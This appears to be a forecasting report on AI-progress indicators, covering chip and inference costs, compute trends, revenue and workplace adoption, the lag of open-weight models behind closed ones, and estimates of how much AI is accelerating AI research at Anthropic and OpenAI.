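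Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score, since compute per dollar rises by about half each year. The rest must come from smaller models, better algorithms and software, and competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls 75-fold a year when a score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

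An early-warning body could use these rates to estimate who will be able to afford a dangerous capability. If prices fall 13-fold a year, something that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about 46 cents in three. The starting price can already be low. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

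Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely depending on what people measure. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about three-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Using the best AI is not necessarily getting cheaper, however. The same paper found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because the top-scoring models use more compute. For real work, somebody also has to check the output, and the cost of people's time does not fall at these rates.

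### How well compute predicts capability

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that AI advances mainly because developers use more compute, both to train models and to run them. Training compute alone is a weaker guide to progress, as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 showed. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for success.

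Epoch AI reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without such reasoning. The trend in training compute, which has grown five-fold a year since 2020, did not indicate this change. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 137. Growth from there of six points a year would have produced a score of about 150 by November 2026, and growth of 14 points a year would have produced 167, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

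The compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to estimate from outside a company. Training compute can be estimated as six times parameters times tokens when a developer publishes the size of the training data, but companies seldom say how many attempts a model made during reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning also increases the compute needed to run a model, which training compute figures don't include. The same model can do better on a hard problem because its user pays for longer reasoning.

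A forecaster therefore also needs to watch the capacity to run models. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year for agents, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which can limit an agent's speed more than arithmetic does.

Secrecy is a growing problem too. In July 2026, a year after the model's release, Grok 4's training run was still the largest on public record, although the trend implied that there should have been one five times as large by then. Outsiders cannot tell whether growth slowed or companies stopped publishing. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies should publish the training compute of each model. They already have the number, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of openness in September.

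Chinese AI models seem to be closer to American ones than the gap in compute would predict. China has about a seventh of America's compute, which amounts to a lag of roughly 15 months if compute grows five-fold a year. But when the UK AI Security Institute measured cyberattack skills, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The comparison is crude, since nobody knows how either country divides its chips between training and use, but it suggests that compute is a better guide to when the leaders will reach a new capability than to how long others will need to copy it.

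### What could slow growth before 2029

Electricity mostly affects how soon data centres can start running. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Doubling the running costs would add only about a tenth to the total over five years, so companies can afford to pay much more for power, but they cannot always get a quick connection to the grid. China has an advantage here because it is building power plants rapidly, which could help it narrow the AI gap, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

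Chips are the tighter limit for China, especially the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per unit of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold, cancelling much of Huawei's gain.

Chips also limit growth elsewhere, although supply can rise quickly. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google doubled in one quarter to two million H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 2. But demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so every large training run uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

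Training compute cannot keep growing five-fold a year for long while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. Developers can close the gap for a time by taking a larger share of the world's chips or training for longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their share can grow at most three to five-fold. If growth in training compute slowed at once to the rate of chip sales, training compute would grow 16-fold in three years instead of 125-fold. At the old rate, 16-fold growth would take about 20 months.

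Money is the least certain of the limits. Anthropic's spending on compute is running at about $40 billion a year. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in three years, more than three times what the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Only extraordinary revenue could pay for that, so growth will almost certainly slow before the end of 2029.

An August 2026 Epoch AI article concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but share prices then fell. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that by 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, was about 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second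 Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, which matters most to companies that cannot fund their plans from profits.

However, a fall in share prices does not reduce the number of existing chips. If spending on AI chips stayed at its 2026 level, total capacity would still be about six times as large after three years, assuming few chips wore out, because chips keep improving and about 70% of the present stock is less than a year old. On the current trend, it would be 36 times as large. A halt to spending growth in early 2027 would hardly affect that year's models, which will train in data centres that already exist or are nearly complete, but it would hold back the models of 2028 and 2029.

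## How widely AI systems are used and how fast they spread

A new capability passes through several stages before it changes much outside the company that developed it. It exists once a model has it, even if only a few employees know. It is available once outsiders can use the model, and adopted once they use it regularly. It has effects when it changes something else, such as employment or the number of computer break-ins. People often take evidence about one stage as evidence about another, as when they conclude from steady employment figures that AI cannot do much.

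| Stage | Indicators | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Developers' internal results, outside testers' results | Whatever a company keeps to itself |
| It is available | Release dates, prices, the date when anyone can download an equivalent model | Whether anyone wants it |
| It is used | Revenue, share of workers and of work, permissions granted to agents | How much the use matters |
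| It has effects | Employment, output, security incidents | Whether AI was the cause |

### Revenue

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). They reached that level sooner than superforecasters had expected, though it equals only about 0.3% of US GDP. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, since companies are unlikely to keep paying more for something that does not help them.

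The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. The apparent acceleration may only reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company earns $10 billion and grows tenfold every year, while another earns $90 billion and grows threefold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company has sped up.

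Revenue also leaves out free use and most use of downloaded models. If prices halve while use doubles, revenue doesn't change. The rental price of AI chips is a useful check on demand. It usually falls by about 30% a year as chips improve, but Todd found that it rose by 30% within four months in early 2026.

### Use at work

The best regular figures on use come from an American survey that asks adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

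The tracker's figure for August 2026 is lower, at 40.5%. About 3,500 workers answer each survey, and with samples of that size, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about three points. Either use at work fell over the summer or something about the survey changed, and one quarter of data is not enough to tell which.

Todd reports that 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, but the underlying survey measures working hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also uses working hours, and its median expert expects a share of 18% in 2030. The share fluctuates. It rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, but the tracker puts it at 5.3% in August.

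The difference between measuring AI use by tasks and by hours will matter more as agents improve. If a worker spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then does a day's work overnight, the survey records ten minutes of use. The share of work hours spent using AI could therefore fall while AI does more of the work.

Workers in the survey said that AI saved them 2.1% of all working hours in August, an average of about 50 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly, while the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. These are people's own estimates, and Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

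Usage figures don't show what people let AI do unsupervised. An agent that prepares payments for a clerk to approve can do less harm than one that pays invoices of up to $10,000 by itself, but a survey of users would count both the same way. An early-warning body could ask firms each year whether their agents may spend money, write to customers or change live software without approval, and up to what limit. A rise in those limits would give earlier warning of accidents than a rise in the number of users.

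### Call centres

Chatbots can do much of the work of a call centre, so effects on employment should show up there early. Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

Other reports seem to contradict this. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes rapid growth in overseas call centres and quotes an economist who thinks AI is helping the industry expand. Both sets of reports could be right if jobs are moving to cheaper countries while the worldwide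 total shrinks. The Philippine figure also includes computing and office work that isn't done by telephone.

Even the global decline is slow, at about 2% a year, and its timing does not prove that AI caused it. The year-on-year falls began in the second half of 2024, so if AI did cause them, its effect appeared in the data almost two years after ChatGPT came out.

Todd sees no large effects on economy-wide output or employment so far. TechInformed reports that a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found productivity gains and only limited job losses in the near term. Employment data can be used to check earlier forecasts, but they come too late to serve as the warning.

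### How soon anyone can download a frontier capability

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model with a given capability and the release of a model that matches it and that anyone can download. Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

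Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average over many months is more useful than the latest value.

Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons. It also found that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within a year. That seems unlikely, because they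 would then have no more advanced closed models to copy.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Prior exposure to the public questions may inflate open models' scores in particular. The choice of tests also affects when open models appear to have caught up with a given closed model. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 equalled OpenAI's GPT-4o with a lag of 71 days, but SemiAnalysis found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

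Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cyberattack skills than Epoch AI's general average. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months. It has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks that the institute built for testing attacks (AI Security Institute, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 was released in June and Kimi's weights came out in November, so the lag on those tests was about five months.

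This lag limits how long a restriction on access can work. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into the control systems of power stations, and lets only vetted defenders use it. Criminals cannot use that model, but five months later they can download another with the same ability. The AI Security Institute points out that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. If the power companies need nine months to replace their vulnerable equipment, criminals have four months to attack it.

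An early-warning body could gain time by learning of the capability before release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a body had learned of GPT-4's abilities when its training ended, it would have had seven months in addition to the lag. Criminals who cannot afford to run the strongest open models will also have to wait longer than the lag.

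### Two opposite cases

If a company had a model that could do most of its researchers' work and kept it for internal use, indicators of availability and use would not register it, even as the company's research sped up. The model would have no release date, price or revenue, and surveys of workers elsewhere would not detect its use. The published open-weight lag would also exclude it, because that lag is measured from public release. Outsiders might notice only when the company's products began to improve faster. To learn of the model earlier, they would need the company's own test results, the share of its computing power used for internal work, or surveys of its staff, such as one in which Anthropic asked 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview.

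Suppose a billion people use a chatbot every week that is no better than the models of two years ago. A capability index would show nothing new, but use indicators would be very high and the chatbot could have large effects. If it gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000 each week, that would be 100,000 people a week. Its benefits could be just as widespread. If American workers do save 2.1% of their hours and spend the saved time on equally productive work, output rises by about 2%, or over $600 billion a year.

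A single score for "AI progress" that averaged capability and use would give a middling value whether capability was high and use low or the reverse, and so would hide the difference. An early-warning body would do better to choose indicators according to the danger. Developers' internal test results matter most for self-improving AI, the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones for criminal misuse, and adoption for jobs.

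### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Some argue that governments have more time than the pace of AI research suggests. AI can transform the economy only once firms, hospitals and ministries adopt it, and they first have to check the systems, train staff, satisfy privacy rules and settle who pays for mistakes. This takes years, however capable the models are, so governments can watch the effects develop and respond.

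For Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), researchers showed nearly 14,000 American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of workers using AI for them. A common method of predicting use from the type of work gives 61% for medical secretaries and administrative assistants, but only 17% of them use it. The researchers think that sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors limit AI use in some kinds of work.

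But some of these delays may shrink. The same researchers found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so each person's use should grow even if models don't improve. Agents may also spread differently from chatbots, because a firm that hands a whole process to an agent does not have to wait for each employee to learn to use it.

The more serious objection is that misuse and internal use do not require wide adoption. A single gang could repeat the $1,000 Firefox attacks described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) even if nobody else adopted AI. A company that uses AI to build its next model needs only its own staff to adopt that AI.

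Slow adoption can make misuse more dangerous, because the defenders are often institutions that adopt AI slowly. A hospital may need a year to approve an AI tool that finds weaknesses in its network, while an attacker can use an equivalent tool the day it is released. But defenders can speed up under pressure. After a wave of serious software flaws became public in October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were busy repairing software. The argument from slow adoption is therefore fairly strong for employment, where a government can expect years between a capability and its full effects, but for cyberattacks it should plan on only the few months that open-weight models take to catch up.

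## How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up progress, forecasts based on past trends will give dates that are too late for new capabilities. A capability that needs three years of progress at the old pace would arrive in 18 months at twice the pace, and sooner still if the pace kept rising. Benchmark scores, time horizons and the cost of a given result would all change faster. A body that makes three-year forecasts should watch how much AI speeds up AI research most closely, because no other indicator affects so many of the rest. Some things would hardly speed up, though, such as the construction of data centres or a hospital's approval of new software.

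METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that, in some economic models, many years of progress could happen in months if AI agents did AI research themselves. So far, AI mostly helps human researchers, and the speedup is much smaller.

### Three kinds of speed-up

People often confuse three quantities. Time saved on a task is how much sooner someone finishes a particular job with AI help. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI help multiplies a researcher's output across all their work, including meetings, reading and thinking. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is than it would be without AI's help.

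Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a good test of labour uplift. A company's uplift is fourfold if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and losing all of it in exchange for its technical staff getting four hours of work done in every hour.

Suppose programming takes up 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 46 (six of programming and 40 of everything else), a labour uplift of 2.2. But research also needs experiments, which depend on chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, better methods arrive about 1.5 times as fast, which is the square root of 2.2. If half of past progress came from larger training runs, and those runs keep growing at their old rate, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast, despite the tenfold speed-up in programming.

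### Surveys and trials

The largest figures come from counting output or asking staff. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

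People report smaller gains from AI when surveys ask more carefully, about the value of their work and not just its speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People use AI for some tasks they would not have bothered to do by hand, and those tasks tend to be worth less. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5 in March 2027.

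People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

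METR has since piloted a different kind of trial, in which everyone works on the same task with a randomly assigned model. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Because the trial measures the gain from one model to the next on one task, it does not give the total labour uplift. But the task has a measurable result, and nobody has to work without AI. Repeating the trial with each new model could show how fast AI's help is improving.

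### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Research acceleration is harder to measure because nobody can rerun the past year without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough study of this kind so far, instead looked for a change in the pace of progress and then tried to work out the cause. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

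METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared how fast they rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to charts on Globaia. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had earlier estimated the new pace at about 1.7 times the old one, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

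The last column of this table converts each estimate into the time needed for three years of progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Time for three years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) | 18 months (12–28) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) | 19 months (13–24) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× | 12–33 months |
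| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4× | 26 months |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate to between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

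METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have trailed its competitors in 2025, in which case part of its later speed came from catching up. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would overstate the earlier pace and make 1.4 too low. The figure is also a less direct measure of Anthropic's acceleration because it includes other companies' models.

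METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

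### Other explanations

METR's critics mostly accept that Anthropic sped up but disagree about the cause. The cause matters because a speed-up from hiring or a new training technique does not itself produce further speed-ups.

In a later comment on METR's findings, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points to reasoning models to explain faster progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled once, with no sign of a second doubling. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the argument about 2024. It finds that the best index score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents were too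 weak to have caused the change.

This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's idea that Anthropic was behind in 2025. It also makes the pace of progress alone weaker evidence that AI is speeding up research, because OpenAI kept up its faster pace for more than a year without much help from agents. But it cannot rule out a large contribution from AI by October 2026. METR had data on how Anthropic's researchers worked, while nostalgebraist had only public scores. If OpenAI sped up again without a new training technique to explain it, that would be good evidence for METR's view.

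Part of the rise could also be a single jump. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. That would still be an acceleration, but extending the steeper 1.9-fold slope for three years would then overestimate progress.

Experiment compute is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips to test ideas on a smaller scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In his formula, the pace of software improvement (better algorithms and training methods) is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would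 account for 55% of the gain, and AI for less, since some of the extra labour comes from hiring. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

How much of a speedup in research to credit to AI, and how much to extra chips, is partly a matter of definition, since AI may be the reason the extra chips are worth buying. The distinction matters to a forecaster because researchers can start using a better model at once, but the world's supply of chips grows at a limited rate.

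### Why a doubling implies tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a three-step calculation to work backwards from METR's result to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. **From overall progress to software progress.** Cotra treats capability as effective compute, which rises with both training compute and better software. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year, two in total. Doubling the total to four means software must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software contributed two units out of three, it would have to go from two to five, or 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

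2. **From software progress to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important and combine by a standard economic formula, named after Cobb and Douglas:

   software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

AI multiplies labour but, by assumption, does not add chips. Labour must therefore grow four- to ninefold, the square of the speedup, to make software progress two to three times as fast.

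3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Researchers find the easy improvements first. When they work faster, they use these up faster, so each month of continued fast progress takes more work than the last. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift needed is perhaps tenfold, though "substantially more or less is plausible".

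A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than having ten times as many staff would, because people on a larger staff get in each other's way. Cotra compares the uplift to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If the exponent were only 0.3, the range would be 10 to 39. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, tripling the speed of software progress would take 4.5 times the labour instead of nine.

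Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold uplift in Anthropic's staff polls. That is weak support, given how badly people judge their own speed. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it is not evidence that AI did. It is still a useful check on claims about labour uplift, because a company that reports tenfold uplift but no change in how fast its models improve has probably measured something other than labour uplift.

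### How much of the research AI can do

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Staff probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise since March may understate the agents' progress.

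This is a modest success rate for a company that says it has an "automated research intern". The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so the company's claim can still be true. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

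Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's role in each one every month. According to Globaia, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad request and a person approved the result. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude did the rating itself, but it agreed exactly with staff 59% of the time, while two members of staff agreed with each other only 35% of the time.

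People still make most of the decisions in AI research. Epoch AI lists 62 research and engineering tasks at frontier companies and rates AI as leading in writing code, generating training data and launching runs. It rates AI as only helping people think when they decide what to work on, what to release and how to divide up computing power. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

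An early-warning body could directly test models' ability to invent by asking them to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The test would stop working once the human method entered the training data, so the body would need a supply of new methods whose inventors had agreed to keep them secret for a while.

METR's estimate of a doubling does not depend on AI inventing anything, because AI can make researchers much more productive by doing the programming while people supply the ideas. But this division of work limits the gain from the present kind of help, since the remaining human work will take up a growing share of the total time. In the earlier example, where programming was 60% of the work, even instant programming would give a labour uplift of only 2.5.

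### Whether the effect will compound

AI progress would keep accelerating if each improvement in AI sped up the next, whereas a single boost to researchers would raise its speed only once. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates this feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Weakness in any one link can stop progress from accelerating.

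In a hypothetical example, each ten-point rise in the capability index takes 50% more research effort than the last, because ideas get harder to find. Each rise also doubles the labour available. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies research effort by the square root of two, or 1.41. That is less than the 1.5 needed, so each ten-point rise takes slightly longer than the last. If each rise tripled labour instead, effort would grow 1.73-fold, and each rise would take 13% less time than the last. Small changes in these numbers determine whether progress speeds up or slows down, and nobody has measured them well.

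Davidson thinks METR's finding refutes the strongest version of the objection about experiment compute, which says that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power grows with it. He argues that progress doubled when labour rose, even though compute kept to its old trend. His argument fails if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster. Davidson found the evidence moderately persuasive, but he thinks a shortage of chips could still slow progress later.

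Running automated researchers also takes chips. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Globaia. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and its heaviest users up to $23,000. The median comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the chips behind it could be running experiments instead. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, and researchers could not find those without larger training runs.

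Cotra's third step already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which means AI help has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady. The share of work that Claude leads grew quickly between March and August, but it started from almost nothing, and the remaining work includes the parts that AI does worst.

*Tasks without clear answers.* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, because a researcher can often measure whether a change made a model faster or more accurate. The loop could therefore continue for some time even if AI's judgement improved slowly. However, judgement about which experiments to run matters more when chips are scarce, so this limit and the first one reinforce each other.

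METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if the pace then stopped rising.

An acceleration in AI progress will be slow to show up in the capability index. At a constant 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would gain about 14 points in six months. If the pace were on course to double within a year, they would gain about 17. Epoch AI's 95% interval for a single model's score can be seven points wide, so a three-point difference would be easy to miss. After a full year, the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a clear difference, but a third of a three-year forecast period would have passed.

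## How a three-year projection is made and how its error grows

People predict AI capabilities three years ahead by extending a past trend, modelling the causes of progress, pooling the judgement of many people, or asking AI systems to forecast. The first two methods produce projections and the last two produce forecasts. Forecasters often start from a projection, so an error in its assumed growth rate can spread to all four methods.

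### Extending a trend

Extending a trend takes a starting value and a growth rate, and it assumes that the growth rate stays the same. For a time horizon, the formula is:

later horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

Suppose the best agents have a 50% horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR could measure reliably before it added longer tasks in November 2026. Over three years, that horizon would double 5.1 times if each doubling took seven months, and nine times if each took four months. The last column below assumes 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years.

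| Doubling time | Growth in 36 months | Horizon after 36 months | Human working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35× | 565 hours | 14 weeks |
| 4 months | 512× | 8,192 hours | 4 years |

An error in the starting value has a limited effect. If the true horizon today is eight hours instead of sixteen, both projected horizons halve, and every later milestone arrives one doubling time late (four or seven months, depending on the projection). An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with the length of the projection.

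In METR's data, the horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period from 2019, but METR saw signs that the doubling time had fallen to four months in 2024. A forecaster therefore has to choose between a long record that may be out of date and a short one that may be a fluke.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much a short record reduces a projection's accuracy. They collected the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared the 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

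The model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a technology that has one bad year does not return to its old trend line. The best forecast therefore starts from the latest value and adds the drift for each year ahead.

This forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the average change was slightly wrong to begin with, an error that the forecaster repeats every year. For a forecast h years ahead from m yearly changes, the two add up to:

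variance of the error = K² × (h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock. With seven years of data, the bracket is 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 for a one-year forecast and 3 + 9/7 = 4.29 for a three-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so the three-year error is √(4.29/1.14) ≈ 1.9 times the one-year error. With two years of data, the brackets are 1.5 and 7.5, and the ratio rises to about 2.2.

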